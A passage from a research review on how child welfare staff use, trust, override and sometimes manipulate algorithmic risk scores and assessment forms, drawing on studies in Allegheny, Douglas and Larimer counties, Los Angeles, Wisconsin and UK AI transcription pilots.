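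A plain number gives staff the most discretion because they decide what counts as high. It also makes decisions less consistent, since one team may treat a 15 as alarming and another may ignore it. A list, such as the 100 foster children in Chor and colleagues' example, leaves each decision to staff but influences which cases they consider. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* reports that New York's child welfare agency defends its scores on similar grounds, arguing that they are only used to pick out cases for employees to review. A default can make decisions more consistent, but staff then have to justify disagreeing with it.

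### When staff see the score, and whether they have to look

For roughly the first half of a four-week trial in Douglas County, Vaithianathan and colleagues report, screening teams opened the risk score before discussing a referral. After that, they discussed the allegation and the family's history and made a preliminary decision before opening it. An early score could save time and might keep a team from interpreting the history to fit its first impression. A late score lets the team form its own view, then gives it a reason to reconsider. The county chose the late score. The designers mention feedback from staff, including a focus group, but no comparison of the decisions made under each approach. With a late score, however, a team that still has several referrals to discuss may not bother to reopen a decision it has just made, even if the score is surprising.

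In the Colorado trial county, a team member looks up the score after someone reads out the full allegation and before the team deliberates. In Allegheny, the screener runs the tool after reviewing the records. This order depends on having enough staff to enter the data, and it has sometimes broken down. When many calls came in at once, staff sorted referrals informally by how serious they seemed, and delays in data entry made the score less relevant. The county brought in data entry specialists in 2018 and pushed for same-day processing in 2019, partly so that referrals likely to be screened out would get a score before that decision.

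In the trial county, managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not require it, and staff faced no professional penalty for ignoring it. Teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of cases where it was available, and Grimon and Mills think teams sometimes looked at it without recording it. Making the score optional leaves the team in control of its own meeting, but the choice mostly belongs to whoever opens the tool, typically the supervisor. A caseworker who would rather judge the allegation without the score still hears it when a colleague reads it to the group.

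Douglas County also debated whether investigators should see the score. An investigator who does not see it may not understand why the team sent her to look into a trivial allegation, and she may miss the chance to offer help that the team had in mind. However, knowing the score may influence how she judges the home. The county decided to withhold the score and to avoid assigning investigations to anyone who had sat on the screening team for that referral. It could probably have reduced the confusion and missed chances to help by giving investigators a short written reason for the visit that left out the score.

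### Who can override, and what the agency records

In Douglas County, the intake manager and an administrator planned to review recommendations to screen out high-scoring referrals as they came up, and to look back periodically at low-scoring ones. The county has no default decision, but a supervisor who knows two managers will read the file may treat a high score much like a default to investigate. Such reviews can catch mistakes before a family's file is closed, but they also put more pressure on staff to investigate than to screen out, unless managers examine low-scoring investigations just as closely.

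A record of overrides could help staff learn. Allegheny's screeners did not usually find out what happened to the families they had screened in or out, so they had little chance to improve. The department plans to give each screener feedback on which overrides seem to help or hurt their decisions. This would be more useful than a count of overrides, which would not distinguish one based on a decisive phone call from one based on habit. But the records could add to the fear of blame that came up in the workshops, unless the agency judges each override by what the screener knew at the time.

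Requiring screeners to give a written reason for departing from the score has similar benefits and drawbacks. They must name the fact that the model lacks, which gives a later reviewer something to check, but disagreeing then takes longer than agreeing. Haim and Vaithianathan's proposed default for the top risk categories would have the same drawback. Asking staff for a sentence when they follow the score too would reduce the imbalance, though in a busy office they might soon write the same sentence each time.

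The three designs compare as follows. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies the trial county as Larimer, and the Douglas start date comes from the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid* page.

| Feature | Allegheny County | Douglas County | Trial county (Larimer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2016 | February 2019, in a randomised trial | November 2020, in a randomised trial |
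| First decision-maker | Call screener | Screening team; a supervisor alone for youth in crisis | Screening team |
| Output | Number or protocol | Number | Number, with the probability in a corner |
| Default | For the two protocols | None | None |
| When staff see it | After the screener reviews the records | After the team reaches a decision | After someone reads out the allegation |
| Is looking optional? | No, a routine step | No, part of the procedure | Yes, but managers encourage it |
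| Going against a high score | Supervisor must approve under the protocol | Supervisor approves; managers planned to review | Team decides unanimously |
| Investigator sees score | No | No | No |

### Showing staff the reasons for a score

None of the designs above depends on telling staff why a particular family scored high. In the trial county, teams knew what kinds of records went into the model but got no explanation of individual scores. The designers and the county had also agreed not to disclose which predictors the LASSO had kept. This secrecy may make the score harder to game, but a team that disagrees with a score of 19 can only guess what produced it.

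In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of risk scores with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado. They began in December 2019 by watching teams work without the model for two days. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each referral, mostly reviewing the details, and decided after a minute or two of discussion. They spent much of the time weighing risk factors, such as a child's young age or an adult's criminal record, against protective ones, such as a mother who had taken steps to keep an aggressive partner away from her children.

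The researchers then split the staff into three teams for a mock session by video. The teams decided real past referrals using the usual information and a score from 1 to 20, then discussed how they had used the score. From this session and later interviews, the researchers built five displays to accompany the score. They tested the tool in two formal studies, one with 12 people from outside the field and one with 13 experts. The display most useful to staff was of factor contributions, which shows how much each fact about the family raised or lowered the score. The researchers dropped a display of similar past cases.

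In a logistic regression, a common way to calculate the contribution of predictor *j* is

contribution = bⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

where bⱼ is the predictor's weight and xⱼ is the family's value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each earlier referral has a weight of 0.3, the average family has one and this family has five. The contribution is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of removal by about 3.3. If a caseworker knows that four of the five calls were malicious ones from a former partner, she can take that contribution out. A 14 percent risk would fall to about 5 percent. Without the display she might well suspect that the old calls had raised the score, but she could not tell whether they mattered a little or a lot.

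Factor contributions can also mislead a caseworker. When two predictors carry much the same information, LASSO may drop one of them, so a fact that seems important to her can appear to contribute nothing. Contributions also do not measure causes, since removing the record of an old referral does not make the home any safer. Zytek and colleagues warn that explanations can create cognitive biases. Staff in their study found factor contributions helpful in prototypes, which is weaker than evidence that the display improves decisions. Vaithianathan, whose team built the score, co-wrote the study with three others.

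Anna Kawakami and colleagues took a related approach in *Why do I care what's similar?* (2022), which *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) cites. They used design concepts for new interfaces to probe the problems of AI-assisted decisions in child welfare. The question in the title suggests impatience with comparisons to past cases, as does Zytek and colleagues' decision to drop their own similar-cases display. The impatience is reasonable, because a tool that matches families on their records alone leaves out the current allegation, just as the scores do. A screener may therefore learn little about this child from the outcome for a similar family.

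Research since these early studies has moved in other directions. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* describes a project, under way by late 2022, to design training materials with Allegheny's workers. The project was meant to involve workers in defining good use of the tool and how to measure it, which interface studies usually take for granted. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a broader shift in human-computer interaction research from models that predict a family's deficits to tools that help workers build on its strengths. This shift responds to requests from parents and staff in workshops, but it does less for counties that still use a risk score. Staff in those counties would benefit from a live test of whether explanations lead to better overrides.

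### Choosing between a default and an optional score

A default changes more decisions than a score alone because staff who do nothing follow it. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that, compared with the period before Allegheny had a tool, the screen-in rate rose by 21 percentage points for children under the high-risk protocol and hardly changed for those in the high band with no default. Other policy changes and the pandemic make the cause uncertain. An optional score can have much less effect. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores, noticed extreme ones and rarely changed a decision to match.

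Whether the default's extra pull is good depends on the cases that staff would have decided differently but don't contest. Suppose that staff working alone would screen out 40 of 100 high-scoring families. Under a default, they argue successfully for screening out 20 of the 40 and let the other 20 be investigated. If failing to help a child is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, the default does more good than harm when more than 1/(1 + *k*) of those 20 families needed an investigation. That is more than four families if *k* is 4, and more than ten if *k* is 1. No model can determine *k*, and a parent who has been through an investigation may choose a very different value from a manager who has reviewed a child's death.

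How well the default works also depends on which families get exemptions. If supervisors tend to win exemptions for the families that least need a visit, the remaining 20 will include more children in danger, and the default will look better. If exemptions go to whichever screener argues hardest, the default mainly rewards persistence. Staff who are too busy to argue then lose their discretion in practice, even though the rules still allow supervisors to override the default.

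The number of decisions that match an optional score is a poor measure of the score's value. In the Colorado trial, access to the score did not increase investigations of high-scoring children, but hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 percent. A team can look harder at an allegation because of the score and still decide against what the score seems to suggest. Using a score this way is less likely to help where staff have little information beyond the records.

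Allegheny combines the two approaches, setting defaults for most of the extreme scores and showing only a number for the rest. If its screeners treat mid-range scores as the caseworkers in Wildeman's study did, they probably decide those referrals much as they would without the tool.

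## What workers say in interviews about trusting and overriding scores

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed Allegheny's screeners and supervisors about five years after the county introduced its tool, and found that many staff still had serious doubts about it. They generally disregard mid-range scores, much as the caseworkers in Wildeman's study did. They told interviewers that a score between 10 and 14 comes with nothing to help them interpret it.

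Staff who doubted the score had four complaints: it was wrong about particular families, nobody could explain it, it predicted something other than what they had to decide, and managers used it to watch them. A worker who says she doesn't trust the score could mean any of these. Only the last is strictly about professional autonomy, and a change that addresses one complaint may not address another.

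| Complaint | What could help | What would miss the point |
|---|---|---|
| The score is wrong about this family | A way to correct the record or add a fact, and a usable override | General training on how the model works |
| Nobody can explain the score | Training, and a display of the main factors | A more accurate model |
| It predicts the wrong thing | A different outcome to predict, or guidance on how two-year risk should affect today's decision | A display of the main factors |
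| Managers use it to watch staff | Rules, agreed with staff, on what managers may do with override counts | Any change to the model |

Kawakami and colleagues recommend something close to most of the responses in the middle column.

### One office in Allegheny County

The researchers spent about 37.5 hours over two weeks at the county's call-screening office with nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. They then interviewed all thirteen, for 47 minutes on average, about how they used the tool, whether they thought it was fair and how they would improve it. After the first visit, they added questions about how staff learned what the tool does and how they discussed scores with each other.

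The county gave the researchers access but took no part in the analysis. To protect staff who criticised their managers, the researchers left even the participant codes off the most sensitive quotations. The thirteen participants share an open office and discuss difficult scores with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same answers from people in thirteen separate offices.

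### Facts the score leaves out

Screeners and supervisors said they decide whether to override a score mainly on the details of the allegation. In one case, a family's score seemed high because the referral included the child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying things about a relative who was visiting the child, so staff screened the family in. Screeners also discounted strings of past referrals when they believed separated parents were reporting each other out of spite.

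Each of these cases needs a different remedy. A screener could take the father out of the calculation if the tool had a proper way to do so. No database records a visiting relative, so the worker needs the power to override the score in that case. The custody calls are harder because the records are accurate, and the screener dismisses them only because of a judgment about the callers' motives. If that judgment is wrong, the screener has ignored a real warning.

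Unlike the Colorado models, the Allegheny model has taken some account of the current allegation since 2018, because screeners wanted it to. But it uses only broad categories, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", so two very different accounts of neglect can count the same.

Staff in Los Angeles County have recently made the same complaint about low scores. In July 2025, three offices there began using a risk model to flag new investigations that they might safely close or pass to a community service. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with social workers, supervisors and managers that October. A referral gets the flag if its score is in the lower half of the range and it meets several other criteria, such as that the hotline did not ask for an immediate response. Over five months, 378 of 2,005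 investigations qualified. Staff at all three offices said the flag sometimes appeared on neglect referrals where the caller's account plainly required an investigation, usually because the family had little history with the agency.

Families with a short history are at lower risk on average, so they should get low scores. But a particular family's history may be short only because the agency has never met them. Staff in all three offices read the caller's account before they meet about closing a flagged referral, which should catch many of these cases. The report comes from the team that built the model, which had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

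Workers describe the same gap in the records when nobody has asked them about a score. In *Qualitative Exploration of Decision-Making Experiences Among Child Welfare Workers*, Ahn, Putnam-Hornstein and McCroskey (2023) held focus groups with ten workers from one California agency and asked what decisions they made, what fairness meant to them, how they felt about the agency's policies and what ideally fair decisions would look like. The workers said they drew on far more information than child welfare data systems hold. The sample is small, and most professionals will say that their work is too complex for a database, but these workers were not reacting to a tool that managers wanted them to use.

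### Guessing what drives a score

Most of the Allegheny staff knew very little about how the tool works. They remembered some training years earlier on how to run it and read the result. The county publishes detailed documentation for outsiders but tells its own staff little, because the designers feared that workers who understood the model would enter data to get the score they wanted.

Screeners tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored families. They looked through a family's history and bet on what the score would be before running the tool. Some ran it with and without a particular relative to see how much that person changed the score. One compared using the tool to "religious faith".

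Workers' guesses about what raises a score were often right. They correctly believed that repeated referrals and younger children raise it. They also believed that larger families score higher, which is only partly true. More parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims raise the score, but the number of children has a negative weight. A screener who dismisses a high score because the family has six children may therefore be correcting for something that lowered the score. One supervisor said public assistance was a factor in scores, although the county had removed welfare records from the model in November 2018.

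Another supervisor ran the tool several times on what looked like the same information and saw the score go from 14 to 7. Under the county's rules, staff decide whether to investigate at a score of 14, but at a 7 the default is not to investigate if every child is at least seven years old. The change may have had a simple cause, such as an updated record, but the supervisor had no way to find out.

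Staff adjusted what they entered even though the county kept most details of the score secret from them, so they had to guess at the effect. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, was wary of entering too many allegations if they would raise it unfairly.

Staff wanted to know which facts and family members had contributed most to a score, and to see how the score would change without one of them. They also wanted better training. One screener said seeing even the top three factors would make the tool feel "collaborative versus telling me what to do". Explanations might therefore ease some of the worry about autonomy, although they would not change who makes the decision. They would probably also prevent some overrides based on false beliefs about the model.

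### A forecast that answers another question

Because they were concerned with short-term safety, some Allegheny staff objected to the two-year forecast itself. They thought it wrong to investigate a family because of what might happen much later. Others accepted that long-term risk could matter but did not know how much weight to give it when the current allegation was minor. A supervisor gave the example of a 15-year-old who is missing school. Records from other programmes may raise the score but have no bearing on whether the teenager goes to school.

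One screener saw a problem with predicting removal because only the agency can remove children, so its involvement with a family raises the chance of the event that the model predicts. The screener also said that managers had described the tool as a way to find families the agency would otherwise miss, but that many families with high scores had been involved with the agency on and off for years.

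All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said they used the score when they were unsure what to decide. One screener gave it more weight in cases such as a dirty house, where she suspected her own values might distort her judgment. The county could issue guidance telling staff to use long-term risk to settle borderline cases, but not to let it outweigh a clear allegation or a clearly trivial one.

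The California workers defined fairness as "promoting equitable outcomes among children and families whose circumstances may widely vary". People who favour risk scores often want similar families to get similar decisions. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict when two families have the same records but different circumstances. *Qualitative exploration of child welfare workers' decision-making experiences and perspectives on fairness* (Ahn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), a later article from the California research, calls on designers to build workers' experience into future tools. Designers who do so will have to choose which kind of fairness the tool should aim for.

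### Who feels watched

Allegheny staff had attended or heard about monthly meetings where the county's analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the protocols. They did not know whether the team considered any particular rate acceptable, but felt they had overridden too often in some months. One supervisor said "someone's watching" to make sure most high-risk referrals go to an investigator. Some screeners and supervisors admitted they sometimes followed the score against their own best judgment.

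Staff who override the high-risk protocol must also write out their reasons, which the designers hoped would make people stop and think. Staff found this tedious, and several doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some found the replies they did get dismissive or even hostile, and felt that the analysts were only explaining why the score had been right. Staff said they now criticised the tool less among themselves and disagreed with it less often. If so, a manager who saw overrides falling could easily conclude that staff trusted the tool more when they had actually become discouraged.

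Supervisors felt pressure from investigators too. One said investigators complained about visits she had approved only because of the protocol, and that she could not easily explain these decisions because investigators never see the score. The same supervisor screened out a family with a score of 13 partly to spare investigators the extra work. Hiding the score keeps it from influencing investigators' judgment, but here it also left the supervisor to take the blame for decisions she disagreed with.

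The county has good reason to count overrides, since it cannot otherwise tell how its defaults are working. The interviews do not establish that it ever penalised anyone for overriding, but workers who believe there is a limit on overrides will act as if there is. Following the score will also feel safer as long as the county examines only overrides, so it could review a sample of decisions that followed the score just as closely. It could also tell staff what it uses the count for.

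Staff in different jobs view this kind of checking differently. For *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems* (2024), Gibbs, Loper and colleagues studied two county agencies through documents, interviews and focus groups. They drew partly on the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people take up a tool when they find it useful and easy to use. How useful staff found the score depended on their role, how complex the score was, how the agency had introduced it, the policies around it and communication within the agency.

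An earlier case study of two county agencies by four of the same researchers, apparently from the same project, gives more detail on roles. For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) conducted 26 interviews and seven observations, then tested their first findings in 11 focus groups with 39 people. Supervisors opened the score during team meetings, as in Colorado, and were the most enthusiastic about it as a source of information and accountability. Staff reported that the score could be inconsistent with the allegation or with legal requirements, that they had trouble understanding it, and that it was awkward to use in a group discussion.

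Front-line workers may dislike the accountability itself, since it means one more person checks their decisions. Supervisors who must approve those decisions gain a way to check them. However, Allegheny's supervisors resented scrutiny from the analytics team just as their screeners did, so people's views may depend more on whether they are checking or being checked than on their rank.

Beginning in August 2021, an earlier pilot in three other Los Angeles offices flagged the highest-risk investigations solely so that supervisors would get involved sooner and more closely. *Risk Stratification Pilot Implementation Monitoring* (Kalisher and Abendroth, 2022) covers the first three months, when 151 investigations, or 7.7 percent, were flagged. Supervisors handling flagged cases rated the pilot more highly than those who were not. Some welcomed the chance to discuss a family with more colleagues.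 Social workers said that flagged cases took a lot of time and that their other families had to wait.

Staff who liked the Los Angeles pilot were getting help with a difficult family while they could still act on it. Staff in Allegheny mostly noticed the oversight afterwards, as a count of their disagreements with the tool. The comparison is loose because the Los Angeles flag did not recommend a decision. Supervisors may also have been less frank in the second survey, because the researchers gave it out during the focus groups. In the 2025 interviews, Los Angeles staff asked for autonomy in a wider sense, over how they ran their own discussions. They wanted procedures that were not too prescriptive, so that each office could adapt them. Two of the three offices had chosen weekly meetings with a structured worksheet, and the third met as needed.

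### When the tool writes the notes

British social workers interviewed in 2024 had views of AI that did not match what their organisations were pursuing. Many councils have since adopted tools that transcribe conversations and draft records. Between spring and autumn 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers about these tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland (CASCAIDr, 2026). Many said the tools saved time. But the interviewees disagreed about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them (Eichler, *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, 2026). They also had no shared view of when it was appropriate to use them (Information for Practice, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*, 2026).

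AI scribes do not recommend what to do about a family, so the worker has no recommendation to override. The risk to professional judgment comes earlier, in deciding what goes into the file. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* describes councils using these tools to draft statutory assessments and care plans, which could put invented content into a record for which the social worker remains legally accountable. Workers may find missing information harder to notice than invented sentences, especially when the draft reads well. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, which analysed files from a Canadian agency, found that language models could follow themes through a case but could not correctly identify the notes relevant to a family's goals, particularly in complex cases.

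In November 2026, the government published non-statutory guidance on AI in social care in England. It covers transcription, summaries, searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support. News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026) reports that Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said the guidance would help keep professional judgment central. The government's main evidence of benefit was time saved. In a pilot in adult social care in Swindon, writing up an assessment took 1.5 hours instead of four. Most council evaluations also emphasise time, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The hours saved may all have been typing, or some may have been time the worker used to think about the case, and measuring the total time doesn't distinguish the two.

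### What workers say and what they do

Interviews cannot show whether an override was correct. The staff who screened in the family with the visiting relative had a sensible reason, but judging their decision would require at least the investigator's findings, which screeners seldom hear. Workers are also more likely to remember and report the times when they noticed something important. Even a full account of the outcome would not establish whether a particular decision was correct, since a sound decision to screen out a low-risk family will occasionally end badly.

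Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* discusses a gap between what people think these models do and their measured effects, and proposes closing that gap to ease concerns. This would help a screener who is mistaken about how the model counts children, but not one who thinks a two-year forecast is the wrong basis for the decision, because her objection is not a factual mistake.

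Staff can also be wrong about how much a score affects them. One Allegheny screener said that the score did not change his recommendations but that he often agreed with it. His decisions would look the same if the score were influencing him without his noticing. Another said that the score had never changed a recommendation. But while a researcher watched, this screener switched from screening a family out to screening it in after seeing a high score, and explained, "I have to recommend it". The score was too low to trigger the high-risk protocol, so no rule required the change. The researchers saw screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool, including this one. If they had only interviewed this screener, they would have recorded that the score had no effect.

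## Observation of workers using scores

An Allegheny screener who disagrees with a score can do little to change it, because it is calculated from existing records. A worker using a structured assessment supplies the answers that produce the result, so she can change it more easily. Researchers found that some of these workers filled in the form without using it to make decisions, and others changed their answers until the result matched their own judgment. The best evidence of what staff do when they can't easily adjust a score comes from recordings of screening meetings in Douglas County.

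### When staff supply the answers

Gillingham and Humphreys (2010) studied child protection workers in Queensland, Australia, who had four Structured Decision-Making tools for handling new referrals and investigations. The workers did not use the tools as the designers intended. Gillingham (2014) reports that staff considered one of the tools, the Family Risk Evaluation Tool, "just another form to fill in" and did not use it to help them decide, so it did little to direct services to the children who needed them most.

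Gillingham and Humphreys also concluded that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. This is harder to establish, because their ethnography of a single department had no comparison group of similar workers who never had the tools. If workers ignored the forms when making decisions, they could not have lost judgment by relying on them. Filling in the forms could still have taken time they might have spent with families, or taught new staff that managers mainly wanted completed forms.

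How freely staff can ignore a form depends largely on what the agency does with the result. Bosk (2017), in *The Goldilocks Problem*, compared two American states that used the same structured risk assessment. She read their policies, made observations and interviewed 66 front-line workers. According to UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, the form covers factors such as earlier neglect allegations and the main caregiver's mental health, then assigns the family one of four risk levels.

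In the first state, once an investigator had substantiated an allegation, the score determined what happened to the case. Of the 35 workers there, about two-thirds were dissatisfied with the policy, and about a third ignored it entirely. In the second state, workers had to complete the form, but the policy did not specify how to use the result. Most of the 31 workers there said it had little or no effect on their decisions.

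Some workers in the first state got round the policy by raising or lowering risk scores so that cases would go where they thought they should. These overrides would look like agreement in the agency's files. If the agency calculated adherence from those files, it would count the workers as following the tool, and a supervisor would find no disagreement to ask about. Bosk describes the strict policy as largely effective in standardising procedures. That is hard to reconcile with a third of workers ignoring it, unless the state standardised the paperwork more than the judgments behind it.

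The strict policy also led workers to escalate the cases of families they would probably not have considered at risk. Megan Feely, who wrote up the comparison with Bosk, gives the example of a parent who takes antidepressants and has a child with autism. The form can label this family as at risk because of two facts that the parent cannot sensibly change. A worker who understood this could escalate the case anyway or falsify the form. Allowing workers to override the result openly, with a written reason, would have been better for the family and for anyone who later had to check the decision.

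Workers also alter scores to help families. *All Unhappy Families* (Bosk, 2015) cites a study from 2000 in which Illinois workers inflated risk scores to obtain services for their clients. Their motive is sympathetic, but where services are short, the places go to families whose workers are willing to exaggerate, and the exaggerated score stays in the file.

*The goldilocks problem* (Bosk and Feely, 2020) attributes the variation to the tool and its setting rather than to individual workers. The developers wanted staff to combine the score with their own judgment but gave them very little guidance on how, so each state had to work out its own approach. This explains the contrast between the two states well. It is less convincing about the first state, where some workers complied with the policy and others ignored it, even though they all had the same form and the same law. That difference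 may have come from their supervisors or from the workers themselves.

### Two tools in one Wisconsin agency

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork at a private non-profit agency contracted by the state of Wisconsin. Saxena sat in on 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff members. The agency takes over after investigators have substantiated abuse or neglect, so its staff were planning for children in care rather than screening referrals. The study focuses on two tools, both of which depend on ratings that staff enter themselves.

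The state requires the first tool, CANS. A caseworker rates a child on 104 items, relying on what the foster parents say about the child's recent behaviour. The designers of CANS meant it to help the people around a child share information. The state has since used the ratings to recommend mental health services, choose among five levels of foster home and set the payment to foster parents, which rises with the child's needs.

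Once the ratings affected how much foster parents were paid, they no longer reliably described the child. Foster parents pressed caseworkers for higher ratings, and caseworkers often gave in because good foster homes were scarce and they were afraid of losing one. One supervisor said that a foster parent who had received $1,500 for a previous child would expect the same for the next. When the tool recommended a residential centre and the centres were full, staff changed the ratings to fit whatever home they could find. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to change ratings without attracting attention.

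Some of the changes were attempts to be accurate. One child became severely ill around the holidays every year, and a foster parent then had to give up work to provide full-time care. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the ratings in advance. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, an earlier study of the same agency, describes a legitimate alternative, which was for the caseworker to request an exceptional payment. But this required extra time and a supervisor's approval, and staff tended to think of it only when the form was due the next day. A quicker way to request the money would probably have prevented some of the false ratings.

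Saxena and Guha call these changes "repair work", the extra labour staff put in to make a badly fitting tool serve families. The agency's programme director similarly said that CANS was in effect a policy, and that caseworkers were there to interpret and bend policy. This defence is reasonable for the child who fell ill every winter, but weaker for the children whom the agency sent to therapy they did not need because someone had exaggerated their problems to raise a payment. One case manager described a therapist asking such a child why he was so sad, and the child answering that he wasn't sad.

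Honest ratings also had a perverse effect. Staff repeat CANS every six months, and the payment falls if the child has improved. Foster parents who took a child to therapy and activities and helped the child settle could therefore earn less than those who made no effort.

The agency developed the second tool, 7ei, itself. Teams use it to discuss how trauma has affected a child and to rate the case in seven areas, including the child's relationships and ability to regulate emotions. It does not predict anything or set a payment. If ratings in any area fall, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on what to do next.

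| | CANS | 7ei |
|---|---|---|
| Who requires it | The state | The agency |
| Who does the rating | A caseworker, mainly from foster parents' accounts | A team, in a meeting |
| What follows from the ratings | Services, a level of foster home and a payment | A discussion and a plan |
| What most interviewees said about their expertise | CANS got in its way | 7ei helped them develop it |
| Main drawbacks | Altered ratings and unnecessary services | Training costs and more work for busy staff |

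The earlier study also sets out a framework for explaining such differences, called Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector (ADMAPS), which has three elements. Human discretion covers expertise, value judgments and the shortcuts experienced staff use. Bureaucratic processes cover resources, training and law. Algorithmic decision-making covers the data a tool uses, the kind of help it gives and how uncertain its results are. On this account, CANS failed because it tried to replace discretion and ignored shortages such as the lack of foster homes, while 7ei supported discretion and the agency backed it with money and training.

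This is a useful checklist for an agency considering a tool, but it doesn't identify which difference mattered. CANS and 7ei differ in almost every respect, so staff might have preferred 7ei because it predicts nothing, because no money depends on it, or because it came with experienced colleagues and time to talk. The state's Legal Permanency Status tool, also covered in the earlier study, provides a partial test. It too tracks cases without predicting anything, and teams complete it together. Yet in 35 of the 40 meetings where teams used it, they left it until near the end and treated it as a requirement. The absence of prediction was evidently not enough to win staff over. The framework can also explain this result by the tool's vague categories and the courts' power over the outcome, but with nine factors it could explain most results.

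Staff may have altered the ratings whose consequences they wanted to change. This explanation is simpler and fits the manipulation at least as well. The agency's leaders seem to have agreed with it. They refused to combine the seven areas of 7ei into a single index because they expected people to manipulate any single number that mattered.

The interviews give limited support for more precise claims. The researchers chose experienced staff, and only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, who deal with foster parents directly. Some of the percentages in the earlier study do not match the head counts printed beside them. Staff often mentioned "the study" that had shown 7ei to work, but only the programme director could find it.

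### Scores that staff cannot edit

Staff have much less room to manipulate a score when the model takes its inputs from government databases. A screening team in Colorado can't delete a family's earlier referrals to lower a score from 19 to 9, or add referrals to get the family help. The team can influence the score slightly through what it enters about the new referral, such as the people involved. Otherwise, staff who disagree with the score have to ignore or override it.

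Caseworkers' opinions still reach these models, but too slowly to help a caseworker who wants a different result today. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* points out that a worker's opinion of risk can sometimes explain most of the variation in whether children are removed, even where the agency uses a quantitative tool. Saxena and Guha give the example of WARM, an older assessment in which two of the strongest predictors of maltreatment were the parents' cooperation with the agency and the stress of caring for the child. Caseworkers rated both without any input from the parents. Any removals that followed from such ratings become training data.

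Families benefit when staff cannot edit the score, because a supervisor can see when a team disagreed with it. If a team screens out a referral with a score of 19, the supervisor can ask why, whereas an altered form would show only an ordinary low-risk family. The restriction also has a drawback for families, because a caseworker who knows that a record is wrong can no longer quietly correct it and has to persuade her colleagues to disregard the score.

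### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

Martin Eiermann, Wildeman and two colleagues studied what teams said to each other when a score appeared. Soon after introducing its tool, Douglas County filmed 52 screening meetings. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals. As part of a randomised trial, the county had assigned some of these referrals to teams that could see the score. Those teams were supposed to open it after reaching an initial decision.

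Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral. They spent three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on their initial deliberation. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score if there was one. All the caseworkers had attended a three-hour training session, but some admitted that they had not read the materials, and they generally knew little about how the score worked. Usually one person in the room could explain what it meant.

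When the score supported the team's decision, staff said so with some satisfaction and moved on to the next family. No one in the transcripts questioned such a score. By contrast, one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and said she did not know what it meant.

Teams were indifferent to mid-range scores partly because they misread the scale. One team could not decide whether a complicated referral justified an investigation, opened the score, saw an 8 and took it to be inconclusive. At the time, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of leaving home within two years, compared with 35 percent for those who scored 20. An 8 was therefore fairly reassuring about the family's past, although it did not reflect the new allegation. As in Larimer County, teams discussed the score but not the percentage displayed with it. If the screen had shown "under 5 percent" in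 large type, the team might have had a more useful conversation.

Staff paid most attention to scores that surprised them, and usually responded by explaining what was wrong with the score. Some of these explanations were sound. In one case, a child had been injured in an altercation with their mother, and a caseworker remarked that the score would have been a 1 without the family's long history, because the model had no data on the injury. In four other cases, the team screened out the referral because the family already had a social worker or the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. State rules allow staff to deal with a new concern as part of an assessment that is already open.

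Other explanations were weaker. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the parents' substance use and the earlier reports were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Nearly everything the model uses is in the past, and it gives a 19 to children with the kinds of history that have often ended in removal. The team may have been right not to repeat the earlier investigation, but the age of the information was weak evidence that the risk had gone.

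Like Allegheny's screeners, staff partly misunderstood which information the model used. They expected parents' criminal records to raise the score because the team could see those records, but the Douglas County model did not use them.

The teams were also more sceptical of some scores than of others. When a score was lower than they expected, they would point out that the family probably had no history with the agency. Nobody mentioned this when the team had already decided to screen the family out, although a low score is just as uninformative about a new allegation in those cases. A team that is reassured when a score of 1 matches its decision may be relying only on the absence of earlier calls.

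### Two changed decisions

Wildeman and his co-authors found only two referrals in which a high score changed the final decision. In both, the team had planned to screen the family out but decided to act.

The first case was an allegation of physical abuse with important details missing. After the team saw a score of 16, one caseworker said the child's lacerations left her undecided. "But that could also be from scratching," a colleague replied. The first caseworker answered that nobody had been able to rule it out. The team learned nothing about the lacerations from the score, but seeing it gave her a reason to raise a doubt the team had been ready to drop.

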